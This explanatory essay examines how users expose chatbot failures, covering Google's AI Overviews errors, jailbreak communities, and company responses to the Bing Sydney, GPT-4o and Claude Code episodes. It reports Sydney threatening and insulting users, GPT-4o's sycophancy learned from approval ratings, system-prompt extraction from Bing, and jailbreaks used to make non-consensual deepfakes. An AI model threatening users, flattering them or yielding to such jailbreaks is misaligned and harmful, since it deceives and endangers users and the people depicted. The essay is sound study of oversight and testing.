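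On 30 May Google published an explanation by Liz Reid, the head of Google Search. Reid admitted that some odd and inaccurate overviews had appeared, and discussed the glue and the rocks. She wrote that almost nobody had asked how many rocks to eat before the screenshots went viral, and that few web pages treated the question seriously. A geological software company had republished the satirical article, so the system found that page and summarised it.

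Reid also wrote that many faked screenshots were circulating. She said people had faked dangerous results about leaving dogs in cars, smoking while pregnant, and depression, and wrote, "Those AI Overviews never appeared." Her denial may well be true. Newton, who was very critical of Google, also thought that many of the most viral screenshots were fake.

Reid encouraged anyone who saw these screenshots to run the search themselves, but this check was much weaker than the claim. By then, Google had made more than a dozen technical changes, including new restrictions on when overviews appeared for health queries, and two of the three topics concern health. If a search on 30 May produced no overview, the screenshot could have been fake, or Google could have blocked the answer since it was taken. Only someone with Google's logs from earlier in the month could tell which.

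In the post, Reid wrote that Google had found content policy violations on fewer than one in every 7 million unique queries that produced an overview. That figure covers only harmful, obscene or otherwise prohibited content, so it leaves out harmless false statements. Because it counts unique queries, a bad answer seen by a million people who typed the same words would count once. Reid also wrote, without giving numbers, that AI Overviews were about as accurate in Google's tests as featured snippets, the short extracts from web pages that Google had already been showing above its results.

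### Did Google fix the errors or the screenshots?

In *Some goofy results from 'AI Overviews' in Google Search*, Willison (2024) mentioned hearing that AI companies talk internally about "screenshot attacks", meaning bugs whose biggest risk is that somebody will take an embarrassing screenshot. This is hearsay and doesn't show how widely developers used the term. But if embarrassment is the main harm to a company from a failure, the company has an incentive to block the exact question in the viral post, because that can avoid most of the embarrassment even if slightly different questions still get bad answers.

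Reid denied that Google simply fixes queries one by one. She listed changes meant to cover whole classes of error: better detection of nonsensical questions, less use of satire, and limits on forum posts and similar material where they could offer misleading advice. Google also restricted overviews for queries where they had not proved helpful.

Google had stopped showing overviews for the original glue queries, but 9to5Google reported in June that a developer, Colin McMillen, had found a new wording that still produced the recommendation. The new overview cited news coverage of the original error, as Fortune (2024) also described. Public exposure had led Google to suppress the answer to the original queries, but it had also created the web pages from which the system repeated the error.

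Later examples suggest the broader fixes were incomplete. Users found they could search for an invented saying followed by "meaning" and get a confident explanation. Google explained "you can't lick a badger twice" as a warning that nobody can trick the same person a second time. Straight Arrow News' *Users catch Google AI Overviews inventing fake facts* describes a search for "milk the thunder" in which the overview cited an article that didn't contain the phrase. A repeat of the search highlighted entirely different sources. Not every made-up phrase worked, so Google's detection of nonsense may have improved without becoming reliable.

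The problem behind the rocks answer, that few web pages address the question, also persisted. The BBC podcaster Thomas Germain published a blog post about an imaginary hot-dog-eating championship in South Dakota and ranked himself first. A day later, Google listed him first among technology journalists known for eating hot dogs, and cited the championship. A Google spokesperson replied, much as the company had about the rocks answer, that most such examples were searches people wouldn't actually do.

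Showing fewer overviews was one remedy that applied to every kind of error. The marketing company BrightEdge estimated that the share of search results with overviews fell from 84% to 15%. Google disputed this, saying BrightEdge's set of queries was unrepresentative. Showing fewer overviews reduces the number of bad ones but does not make the remaining ones more accurate.

We need systematic tests, rather than viral examples, to judge accuracy. The Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a syndicated New York Times article from 2026, reports tests by the startup Oumi, which ran 4,326 searches using factual questions from the SimpleQA benchmark. AI Overviews answered 85% correctly in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after Google upgraded the underlying model. The correct answers also became harder to check, because the share whose linked pages did not fully support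 them rose from 37% to 56%.

Google objected that the benchmark contains mistakes and doesn't resemble what people search for. An error rate on quiz-like questions may not carry over to ordinary searches. Oumi also used AI to grade the answers, which introduces some further errors.

The same article estimates that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers an hour, apparently by assuming that each of Google's 5 trillion searches a year produces an overview. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, submitted 55,393 trending searches from the United States in March and April 2026. Only 13.7% of them produced an overview, although the rate was 64.7% for searches phrased as questions. Applying the 13.7% rate to all searches, and keeping the 9% error rate, gives a rough guess of 7 million wrong answers an hour.

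Xu and colleagues also split the overviews into 98,020 claims and compared each with the pages cited for it. Of these claims, 11.0% lacked support. The cited pages contradicted or conflicted with 4.1%, and the text the researchers could retrieve didn't address another 7% or so. A claim can lack support and still be true, so the 11.0% figure isn't an error rate.

Two other studies looked at sensitive subjects. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (2025) examined searches about pregnancy and baby care, 322 of which produced both an overview and a featured snippet. The two were inconsistent in 32.3% of cases. If at least one answer was wrong in each of those cases, and the two features are equally accurate, as Google had said, then each was wrong at least 16% of the time on these questions. In July 2026 the nonprofit Common Sense Media rated Google's AI search features an "unacceptable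 risk" for children after running more than 2,600 searches from child accounts. It found inaccurate information and poor handling of mental health crises, and Google rejected the criticism (Bonggolto, 2026, *Google Search AI is under fire after safety report slams its safeguards*).

None of these studies has a matching measurement from May 2024, so nobody outside Google can say how much of the current accuracy is due to the fixes that followed the glue and rocks answers. The studies do reveal errors that screenshots rarely would. In one of Oumi's examples, an overview gave 1987 instead of 1986 as the year Bob Marley's home became a museum. Few people would notice that error or find it funny enough to screenshot.

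### The liar's dividend

Because forgeries exist, a person or company can dismiss genuine evidence as fake. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron called the benefit of doing so the liar's dividend. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) tested whether politicians can benefit this way.

Five survey experiments between February 2021 and November 2022 involved 15,287 American adults. Each participant read about or watched a video of a real scandal in which one of four former politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, had made an insensitive or embarrassing remark. In four of the experiments, the politician then either gave no response or falsely claimed that the story was misinformation. One version of the false claim emphasised how hard it is to know what is true, and the other blamed political opponents. Participants then rated how willing they were to support,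 defend, vote for and donate to the politician.

The table shows how much support changed compared with no response, measured in standard deviations, which describe how widely people's answers spread. The researchers cite a convention that treats 0.1 as a small effect and 0.2 as a medium one.

| False claim | Scandal in text | Scandal on video |
|---|---|---|
| "It is hard to know what is true" | +0.17 | No significant effect |
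| "My opponents are behind this" | +0.21 | No significant effect in 2021; +0.14 in 2022 |

In the first experiment, about 44% of those who read about the scandal and saw no response said they would not support the politician. The false claims reduced this to between 32% and 34%, and they worked on supporters, independents and members of the other party. In a further text-only experiment, claiming misinformation produced 0.10 standard deviations more support than apologizing. It did not do significantly better than a plain denial, so the misinformation claim may add little to a false denial.

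The difference between text and video may be shrinking. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, showed 182 German-speaking participants a genuine video of an American politician slurring a speech, along with the allegation that the politician was drunk. Participants then read either the politician's apology or the politician's false claim that the video was a deepfake, meaning a fake made with AI. They rated the politician's leadership ability about 1.2 points higher on a seven-point scale after the false claim than after the apology.

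This doesn't directly contradict Schiff and colleagues, whose video experiments compared lying with silence. An apology for being drunk at work confirms the allegation, so some of the gap probably reflects the damage done by confessing. The sample was also small and mostly students. But participants who read the deepfake claim were more likely to think somebody had manipulated the video, so at least some of them seem to have believed the lie.

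Neither study tested a company or a chatbot. A screenshot of a chatbot is an image of text, which is easier to fake than a video, so readers may find a claim of forgery about as plausible as they did for written scandals. Companies have fewer devoted supporters than politicians, but the effect also appeared among independents and opponents, which suggests that it doesn't require loyalty. It is unknown whether a denial that gains a politician support would also keep customers using a product.

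The biggest difference is that outsiders can often reproduce a chatbot's mistake, but they can't make a politician give the same speech again. In one of the experiments, Schiff and colleagues added a fact-check that rejected the politician's false claim, and the gain in support disappeared. This is modest evidence, because the gain was only 0.08 standard deviations without the fact-check. Still, a reporter who reproduces a bad answer provides much the same kind of check.

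Google admitted that the glue and rocks answers were real, so it was not seeking a liar's dividend on them. Its warning about fakes was at least partly true, whereas the experiments tested only false claims. A true warning could still lead people to doubt genuine screenshots that the company never mentions. A company that wanted to lie would be safest denying a failure that appears rarely or that it has already removed, because outsiders who tried to reproduce it would probably fail.

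## Jailbreak communities as observers

A rare failure is much easier to reproduce once somebody knows how to trigger it. Since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, loose groups of hobbyists and professionals have worked out such triggers by writing jailbreaks, comparing results and posting what they find. They are far fewer than ordinary users, but they look for failures on purpose.

### Who takes part and why

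For *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (2023), Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 of these people in December 2022 and January 2023. They first approached the most active members of online discussions, then asked them to suggest others. The participants included professors, software engineers, an artist and an inventory worker at a cannabis farm. Eight had doctorates, and two had not gone beyond high school. Most were men. The researchers approached twelve people who were not men, and only four agreed to talk.

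Most did it in their own time, out of curiosity or for fun, and typically spent 15 minutes to an afternoon on each attempt. Some enjoyed the attention. One had asked ChatGPT to rewrite a rap song in the style of *The Canterbury Tales*, and about 100,000 people saw the result. Many also worried about what the technology might do, and one wanted the public to see how quickly a clever opponent could break the safeguards. A minority had professional reasons, such as a job testing AI systems or the hope of getting one.

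Inie and colleagues call the activity red teaming, after military exercises in which one group plays the enemy to find weaknesses. They describe it as non-malicious, but this partly reflects their choice to study people who share their methods openly. They also acknowledge that participants were unlikely to confess a crime to them. The interviews took place when ChatGPT was only weeks old, so they are better evidence about the people who started these communities than about those who joined later.

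The participants had firm norms about giving credit. One, who had written a popular blog post collecting jailbreaks, insisted that most of the examples were other people's work. But most participants kept no organised record of their prompts or the chatbot's answers, though many thought they should. The community's knowledge was scattered across the internet, largely in screenshots.

Users exposed failures within hours of each big company's release of a new model, and the findings spread quickly. Some professional testers built their own methods by copying what people were doing on Twitter. In a later interview study, *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), researchers commonly said they had taken up the subject after seeing users get around safeguards and share the conversations. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that Reddit and Discord carried most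 shared jailbreak prompts until August 2023, after which websites that collect prompts supplied more than three quarters. One Reddit forum in the study's data, r/ChatGPTJailbreak, had about 13,500 members.

### What deliberate searching adds

In the earlier invented case of an obvious public failure, ordinary users produced one post for every 200 million conversations.

Suppose a jailbreaker tries 50 prompts, each with a 2% chance of producing the same failure. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. The jailbreaker knows what to look for and probably wants to post it, so few successes are lost at the later steps. Ten people making 50 independent attempts each would almost certainly succeed. In practice they borrow one another's ideas, so their attempts are not fully independent and the true chance is lower. Even so, a small group could expose a failure that would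 otherwise take hundreds of millions of conversations to come to light.

When someone in a jailbreak community posts a successful prompt, others try it, change it and report whether it still works. This can reveal whether a company has fixed a problem or only blocked one wording. But the results go out of date quickly. Inie's participants saw methods stop working from week to week, partly because developers could read about them too.

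Members of jailbreak communities look for failures that are fun to find, so they miss many others. Inie's participants described games in which they tried to get a chatbot to supply drug recipes, ideas for crimes or a case for cannibalism. Nobody mentioned trying to make it misstate a tenant's deadline for contesting an eviction, an error that breaks no rule a jailbreaker could enjoy breaking. Several participants doubted that the offensive outputs that attracted the most press attention were the most harmful.

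Some members look for the system prompt, which an ordinary bad answer rarely reveals. Recovering it can show whether a company told its chatbot to behave in a certain way.

### The recovery of Sydney's rules

On 7 February 2023 Microsoft opened a limited preview of a new chatbot in its search engine, Bing. The next day Kevin Liu, a Stanford student, got the chatbot to print what appeared to be its system prompt. *Bing Chatbot Exposes Confidential Instructions After Prompt Injection Attack* (2023), an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, records the disclosure.

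The text referred to the chatbot by a codename, Sydney. Willison (2023) published an extract on 9 February, crediting Liu. It included rules against revealing the codename and against writing jokes, poems or stories for influential politicians, activists or heads of state. Sydney was to refuse requests for the rules because they were "confidential and permanent". If the text was genuine, the chatbot broke one of its rules by printing them.

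Some people suspected a hoax, according to WinBuzzer (2023). Liu could have forged the text, or the chatbot could have made it up, as chatbots often do when they lack an answer. The second possibility would have given Microsoft a convenient interpretive denial, since it could have admitted that the chatbot printed the text but denied that the text was ever the chatbot's instructions.

TIME's *The New AI-Powered Bing Is Threatening Users. That's No Laughing Matter* describes Marvin von Hagen as a 23-year-old student from Germany and a former Tesla intern. On 9 February he obtained the same instructions with a different prompt. A chatbot that was inventing rules would probably have given him different ones, so his result made that explanation much less likely.

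His result was still not proof. Liu's text was already online, so a forger could have copied it. Bing could also search the web, so it might in principle have found Liu's post and repeated it. Outsiders had little time to rule this out, because by Friday 10 February Microsoft seemed to have stopped the chatbot from revealing the rules.

Microsoft told journalists that Sydney was an internal codename for an earlier version of the chat feature and that it was phasing the name out. On 14 February its director of communications, Caitlin Roulston, confirmed to The Verge that the rules were genuine. The two students could show what the chatbot printed, but only Microsoft could compare it with the real instructions. Even a genuine list may be incomplete, and a chatbot does not always follow its rules. Still, when Sydney's hostile conversations with users became famous that month, the public already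 had an authenticated list of Microsoft's instructions to the chatbot.

### Does a provoked failure count?

Companies often respond to a jailbreak by arguing that the user deliberately provoked it, so it reveals the user's intentions and little about the product. Whether this argument holds depends on what the company had claimed.

The overall failure rate, p, is an average over everything that people type:

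p = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + w₃f₃ + …

Here w₁ is the share of ordinary conversations that contain a particular input, f₁ is the chance that the chatbot fails on that input, and so on for every other input. A jailbreaker finds an input with a high f but doesn't learn its w, which may be close to zero.

Suppose a strange prompt makes a chatbot fail 90% of the time but appears in only one of every 100 million ordinary conversations. If the chatbot has 100 million conversations a day, it will fail this way about once a day. The company could truthfully say that ordinary users almost never see the failure, but not that it is impossible.

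People can easily mistake one prompt's failure rate for the model's failure rate across all users. One participant in Inie's study described people who find a prompt that produces toxic text, run it 100 times, get 12 toxic answers and announce that the model is "12% toxic". The 12% applies only to that prompt. To estimate the rate for other users, they would need the company's records of what those users type.

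| What the company claims | What a jailbreak that others have reproduced shows |
|---|---|
| The chatbot cannot produce this | The claim is false |
| Our safeguard stops everyone who tries | The claim is false |
| Our safeguard stops nearly everyone who tries | Little, unless people also count the failed attempts |
| Ordinary users do not encounter this | Almost nothing |
| We have fixed it | The claim is false if the jailbreak still works; if it has stopped working, a reworded version may succeed |

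Even the first row needs care, because a chatbot can produce a text without having the skill that the text suggests. If a jailbroken chatbot writes a recipe for a drug, it has failed to refuse, but the recipe may be wrong. Only someone with the relevant knowledge can tell whether it would have helped a criminal.

The objection is strongest when the user is the only person who could be hurt. Inie and colleagues write that someone who goads a chatbot for twenty turns to get a toxic answer will probably not be very shocked by it. If the chatbot reveals sensitive information, the number of turns matters much less, because the information has been exposed and someone else may get it in fewer turns.

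The objection that jailbreakers deliberately provoke the failures they report is weakest for safeguards meant to stop misuse. These safeguards exist because some users have bad intentions, so imitating such a user is the right way to test them. A company can't excuse their failure by saying that ordinary users don't try to get around them. The user's intent also doesn't always account for the output. Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (July 2026) reported that a prompt had produced such images on both ChatGPT and Grok without explicitly asking for them.

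Publishing a jailbreak can also make the failure more common. If 10,000 people copy the strange prompt from a forum and try it the same day, the number of failures that day rises from one to about 9,000. Many of them will only be curious, but some may want to use the result against somebody.

### Why platforms and developers restrict jailbreaking

In December 2025 Reddit banned r/ChatGPTJailbreak, which had more than 229,000 members. PiunikaWeb, a technology news site, reported the same day that the ban notice cited Reddit's Rule 8, which covers interference with the normal use of the site. One user said Reddit had given the community no warning.

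The best argument for such bans is a case of misuse that month. *Tech users exploit Google, OpenAI AI to create bikini deepfakes* (Mwende, 2025) summarised an investigation by WIRED magazine into Reddit users who exchanged methods for making Google's Gemini undress women in photographs. One user posted a picture of a woman in a sari and asked others to put her in a bikini, and another supplied the fake. Reddit removed both posts after WIRED alerted it, and its spokesperson cited a sitewide ban on intimate images made without consent. Reddit had also banned the forum that hosted the discussion. The subject and timing suggest that this was r/ChatGPTJailbreak, although the spokesperson cited a rule other than Rule 8.

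The woman in the photograph had done nothing to provoke the users who did this, and they were not testing a product for anyone's benefit. Their behaviour also shows that Inie's findings about motives are weak evidence about a forum with 229,000 members. Publishing a prompt lets strangers verify a failure, but it also lets them repeat the abuse. A jailbreaker who publishes only the output protects potential victims but leaves readers with a screenshot they cannot check by running the prompt themselves.

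Closing a forum doesn't fix the chatbot, however. In WIRED's limited tests, simple requests in plain English were enough to turn photographs of clothed women into bikini deepfakes, so people didn't need a forum's expertise. The forum's openness had also helped WIRED find the abuse and question the companies about it. OpenAI told the magazine that earlier that year it had loosened some restrictions on showing adult bodies in non-sexual situations, but that it still prohibited altering another person's likeness without consent.

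PiunikaWeb reported that many of the forum's former members were moving to Discord, where outsiders often need an invitation to see a group's discussions. If most of them continued there, the ban may have reduced what journalists and researchers can see more than it reduced jailbreaking. It also hid years of public posts about which prompts had worked on which models.

X changed its terms at about the same time. Its *Updates to our Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) made users responsible for their prompts and the resulting outputs from 15 January 2026, and announced new prohibitions on interfering with X's services. The new terms list "jailbreaking" among the forbidden ways of bypassing the platform's controls. CryptoSlate's *X claims the right to share your private AI chats with everyone* reports finding no such wording in the comparable part of the 2024 terms. The jailbreaking clause also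 covers people who test Grok through its public replies on X, which outsiders can check without a screenshot.

People who use Grok outside X have a separate contract with its developer, now called SpaceXSI. SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026), last updated on 27 October, allows the company to suspend or delete an account without notice if it decides "at our sole discretion" that the user has broken its rules or could cause risk or harm to the company or anyone else. The user can appeal by email. OpenAI told WIRED that it bans accounts for making explicit deepfakes, which few people would object to. But a tester who loses an account may also lose the original conversation and the means of repeating the test, and a broad rule leaves testers unsure what will get them banned.

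### Protection for good-faith testing

Longpre and colleagues proposed two voluntary commitments by AI companies in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). A legal safe harbour would protect people from legal action over good-faith research in the public interest, and a technical safe harbour would protect them from account bans for the same research. They would have to follow the established practice for reporting security flaws, which usually means telling the company privately and giving it time to fix the flaw before publishing.

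For Longpre and colleagues, the most important condition was who judges whether a tester acted in good faith. Meta and Anthropic already offered testers some protection at the time, but kept that judgement for themselves. A company embarrassed by a disclosure has an interest in finding that the tester acted in bad faith, so this protection gives testers little security.

These protections would not have covered the people who made the bikini deepfakes, because they were not doing research. In principle, companies could punish abuse and still protect testing by looking at what each person did with a jailbreak, whereas a ban on an entire forum treats testers and abusers alike.

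The proposal fits hobbyists less well. Most of Inie's participants were tinkering for fun, kept poor records and posted their results for others to enjoy. Few would have met a security researcher's standards, and a rule requiring private reporting first might have excluded Liu and von Hagen too.

Private reporting also limits what the public can learn. If a company repairs the chatbot before the tester publishes, nobody else can reproduce the failure, and the company can more easily dispute how serious it was. A tester can reduce this problem by keeping full records and having an independent person repeat the test before the company hears of it. This is reasonable to expect of a university group, but much less so of someone who found the failure by accident.

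## How users' reports led companies to admit failures

Once a failure is public, the company has to decide what to say about it and how soon. Companies' response times varied widely across three well-documented episodes. In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot, codenamed Sydney, insulted and threatened some of its first users. In April 2025 an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT too flattering. In March and April 2026 programmers complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had become forgetful and careless.

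| | Bing's Sydney | GPT-4o | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch or change | 7 February 2023, after earlier tests in India | 24–25 April 2025 | 4 March, 26 March and 16 April 2026 |
| First known user reports | 23 November 2022; many more from about 12 February 2023 | By 27 April 2025 | Early March 2026 |
| First published explanation | 15 February 2023 | Week of 28 April 2025 | By 14 April 2026 |
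| Fixes | 17 February: limits on conversation length | 27 April: new system prompt; 28 April: start of the return to the older model | 7, 10 and 20 April |
| Fullest admission | 21 February 2023 | 2 May 2025 | 23 April 2026 |
| Time from first reports to fullest admission | 90 days from the first complaint; about 9 from the wave of posts | About a week | About seven weeks |

### Sydney and the complaint nobody followed up

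The first known complaint about Sydney's hostility came 11 weeks before the launch. On 23 November 2022 Deepa Gupta, a user in India, wrote on Microsoft's support forum that the chatbot "became rude" after Gupta compared it to a robot named Sofia. *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’* (Mollman, 2023) quotes some of the replies Gupta shared. When Gupta threatened to report the chatbot, it called this useless and added, "No one will listen to you or believe you."

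For nearly three months, that was close to the truth. According to Semafor, a customer service representative replied, "I'm not quite sure I understand your post. Is this regarding a Bing issue?" Another user wrote that Microsoft should either remove the bot or fix it completely. In *What did they know, and when did they know it?*, the scientist and AI critic Gary Marcus points to another complaint on the forum, dated 5 December, about similar behaviour.

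Gupta had recognised the failure and posted it publicly, so only attention was missing. The forum covered all of Microsoft's products, few people had heard of Sydney, and ChatGPT was still a week from release, so a rude chatbot was probably not yet news. The post was also imperfect evidence, because Microsoft could have argued that Gupta had provoked the chatbot. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* describes Gupta swearing at it and threatening it.

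Microsoft opened the new Bing to a limited group on 7 February 2023, and strange conversations reached social media within days. *Bing* (Willison, 2023) reproduces one from 12 February, in which a Reddit user asked where the new *Avatar* film was showing. The chatbot answered that the film wasn't out yet and insisted that the year was 2022. When the user's phone showed a different year, the chatbot suggested that the phone might have a virus. Eventually it wrote, "You have not been a good user. I have been a good Bing." Willison thought the conversation looked like a prank but judged it genuine, because it resembled other people's examples and the user's comment history seemed normal.

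The most famous conversation lasted two hours. The chatbot told Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at The New York Times, that its name was Sydney, that it wanted to escape the search engine and that it was in love with him. Roose was "deeply unsettled", as Mollman (2023) reported that week, and his newspaper put the exchange on its front page.

Microsoft first responded on 15 February, in *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week*. The company reported that 71% of ratings for the AI-powered answers were positive, but admitted that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive or "be prompted/provoked" into unhelpful replies in the wrong tone. It suggested that this happened because very long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and because the model sometimes copied the user's tone. It added that this took a lot of prompting,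 so most people would not run into it.

The published conversations only partly fit that explanation. The *Avatar* fan sent about a dozen messages, but the chatbot got the year wrong near the start, and the fan did little to provoke it beyond correcting it. Marvin von Hagen, one of the students who had recovered Sydney's rules, asked a leading question: whether the rules mattered more than not harming him. The chatbot replied, "I will not harm you unless you harm me first". His question was apparently the first message of the conversation, because the reply begins "Hello, this is Bing", and the chatbot's rules limited introductions to the beginning of a conversation.

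On 17 February Microsoft limited users to 5 turns a session and 50 a day, where a turn is one question and one reply. Microsoft justified the limits in *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat* with its own data, in which only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. Popular Science's *Microsoft changes Bing chatbot restrictions after much AI-generated weirdness* reported that Bing also stopped discussing itself. Microsoft could impose the limits quickly because it didn't need to know exactly why the model turned hostile. The limits also stopped outsiders from repeating Roose's two-hour test, so nobody outside Microsoft could tell whether the model had improved or simply had less time to misbehave.

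Many users wanted their long conversations back. Microsoft raised the limits to 6 turns a session and 60 a day on 21 February, and by June it allowed 30 a session and 300 a day, according to Windows Central's *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30*. In its February announcement, *The new Bing and Edge – Increasing Limits on Chat Sessions*, Microsoft attributed the trouble to "a handful of cases". It described such long sessions as "not something we would typically find with internal testing", and said it was running a public preview to find unusual uses.

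Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, went further and told Roose that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". That overstates the difficulty, because any employee could have had the same kind of two-hour conversation as Roose. By Microsoft's own figure, a random sample of 1,000 early conversations would have contained about ten with at least 50 messages. The more modest claim that Microsoft's testers usually kept their sessions short may well be true.

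### Did Microsoft know?

In February 2023 Mikhail Parakhin, the Microsoft executive responsible for web services, wrote on Twitter that Sydney had run in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". Gupta's post disproved this. Ben Schmidt, who worked at a data-mapping firm, drew attention to the post on 20 February, and Marcus publicised it the next day. Semafor reports that Parakhin later acknowledged that the team had apparently missed some cases.

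A longer version of the tweet on Marcus's site calls the problem "a genuine surprise" and lists accuracy, responsible AI and security as the team's priorities. The customer service representative's bafflement supports this account, since it suggests that the complaint never reached anyone who worked on the chatbot. Microsoft therefore probably failed to look at its own forum, rather than reading the complaint and burying it. Only its internal records could settle this. When Mollman asked about Gupta's exchange, Microsoft did not comment on it and referred him to a general blog post. The forum has since gone offline, but Willison (2023) links to an archived copy of the complaint.

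Microsoft was less open about the tests. It did not at first reveal that it had tried the chatbot in India, and its spokesperson then described the Indian product as a chat feature "based on earlier models". In June 2023, The Tribune's *OpenAI warned Microsoft to go slow on integrating its AI into Bing* reported a Wall Street Journal finding that OpenAI, which supplied the model behind the new Bing, had warned Microsoft before the launch that reducing strange responses might take time.

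Microsoft gave users in India an early version of ChatGPT before finishing a mandatory safety review, according to a 2026 *New Yorker* investigation quoted by the blogger Zvi in *OpenAI #16*. *Former OpenAI employees testify at Musk trial* (Shopifreaks, 2026) reports that Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, testified in court that the model was GPT-4 and that it was released through Bing before the companies' safety board had evaluated it. Microsoft's spokesperson Frank Shaw had told The New York Times that the Indian tests did not involve GPT-4, but Madhyamam reports that the company later confirmed they did.

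Shaw's statement was a literal denial, and it was false, whether or not he knew that. Users in India could not have exposed it, because they couldn't tell from a reply which model wrote it or whether a safety board had approved the release. These accounts are good evidence that Microsoft skipped a safety check, but they don't establish which model insulted Gupta, or that Microsoft knew about Sydney's hostile replies and hid them.

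### GPT-4o and the tests that approved it

OpenAI moved much faster. It began withdrawing the flattering update on 28 April 2025, four days after starting to release it. It published a short explanation within days and the full postmortem on 2 May.

Before the release, OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions of a product. According to OpenAI, its A/B tests look at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' preferences between answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. But OpenAI had also trained the updated model partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If the model had learned to earn approval by flattering people, the flattery would have improved its results on a test that measured approval. OpenAI has conceded that the test lacked the signals needed to detect the problem.

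The size of the test may have mattered too, because a share of unhappy users that is easy to miss in a trial can be hard to ignore after a release. Suppose, to use invented figures, that one user in 10,000 complains publicly about the flattery and that the test has 20,000 users. The test would then produce about two complaints, which a company could easily overlook among thousands of approving ratings. OpenAI's short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, gives the number of weekly users at the time as 500 million, which at the same rate would mean 50,000 complaints.

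Other checks were designed to find different problems. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI was extending its tests for false statements and deception, but had used them more to track progress than to block launches. Some of its researchers were studying emotional reliance and how models mirror users, but this work was not yet part of the release process. Nobody had explicitly told the expert testers to look for sycophancy, and some worried more about the change in tone and style.

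OpenAI therefore seems not to have known that it was releasing a sycophantic model, though it did know at launch that some testers had misgivings. In its short explanation, the company left these out and blamed its excessive focus on short-term feedback. In the postmortem a few days later, it disclosed them and called the decision to launch wrong.

A brief notice written around the time of a rollback will omit things, so the differences between the two accounts are weak evidence of concealment. But if OpenAI had published only the first explanation, the public would have had an apology and a plausible cause but would not have known that staff had sensed a problem before the release.

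OpenAI promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block future releases even when the metrics looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early and to announce even subtle changes, along with their known limitations.

### Claude Code's three faults

Claude Code reads, writes and runs code for programmers, so a single request can involve many steps. When it performs badly, the programmer may see only an ordinary mistake that a person could also have made. Anthropic's postmortem of 23 April 2026, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, traces users' complaints about its quality to three changes.

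On 4 March Anthropic lowered the tool's default "effort", a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts, from high to medium. At high effort the model sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort had given slightly less intelligent results but was much faster on most tasks. Users could still choose high effort, but most stayed with the default. Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.

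The fault of 26 March was harder to find. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning so that the model can refer back to why it made each edit. Anthropic meant to delete old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, to save money and time. Because of a bug, the program kept deleting reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session, leaving only the latest block. The model still had a record of its actions but less and less of the reasoning behind them, so it repeated itself and chose odd tools. Anthropic believes the bug also made users reach their usage limits sooner, because the servers could no longer reuse stored work. The company fixed the bug on 10 April.

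Six days later Anthropic added a system prompt instruction to keep text between the model's actions to 25 words and most final replies to 100. Several weeks of internal testing had found no problem. During its investigation, the company ran a wider set of tests, and one showed a 3% drop in performance. Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

Anthropic writes that neither its tests nor its own use of the product at first reproduced the problems users had reported. The bug was harder to reproduce because employees were running an internal experiment on their version of the software. A separate change to the display of reasoning hid the bug in most sessions, even when they tested the public version. The bug had also passed human and automated reviews. Anthropic later gave the faulty code and the surrounding files to two of its models. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug, but the older Opus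 4.6 did not.

### What users measured and how Anthropic replied

Some users had measured the decline themselves. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, describes an analysis on the programmers' site GitHub that appears to be by Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD. She found that between late February and early March, Claude Code had stopped reading several files before making a change and had begun editing much sooner. It also made more mistakes, stopped too early and needed more help. She linked these changes to less reasoning and called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks".

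Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied that she was probably misreading at least part of the data. He wrote that the model's reasoning had not shrunk and that Anthropic had only stopped showing users the full reasoning trace. This was a fair objection to estimates based on the length of the visible trace. It does much less to explain why the tool read fewer files before editing, since observers can count file reads without seeing the trace.

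Cherny did acknowledge that Anthropic had lowered the default effort. He said the company had done so because users had complained about how much text the model processed for each task, and that it had told users in a pop-up message. A company spokesperson pointed out that the change was also in the changelog, the public list of updates. But lower default effort could not explain the experience of Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a research manager at Microsoft, who wrote that he had set effort to the maximum and still found the tool sloppy and repetitive. The deletion bug would fit his description, although his post alone isn't enough to establish the cause.

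Nolan (2026) writes in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* that Anthropic had at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame, and later that it had made some of the changes for their benefit. Several users called this gaslighting. One of them, the engineer Muratcan Koylan, wrote that Anthropic's replies had made people question the quality of their own work. Such self-doubt is a particular danger when software gets worse gradually, because users who blame themselves are unlikely to report a failure.

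The other measurements in that article vary in quality. Dave Kennedy, who runs the security company TrustedSec, told Forbes that his team had recorded a 47% fall in the quality of Claude's code, based on defects, security problems and completed tasks. The drop is large, but it comes from one team's work. The security company Veracode found that Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of its tasks, compared with 51% for the older Opus 4.1. A difference of one percentage point is poor evidence of a decline, and Opus 4.7 came out on 16 April, long after the complaints began.

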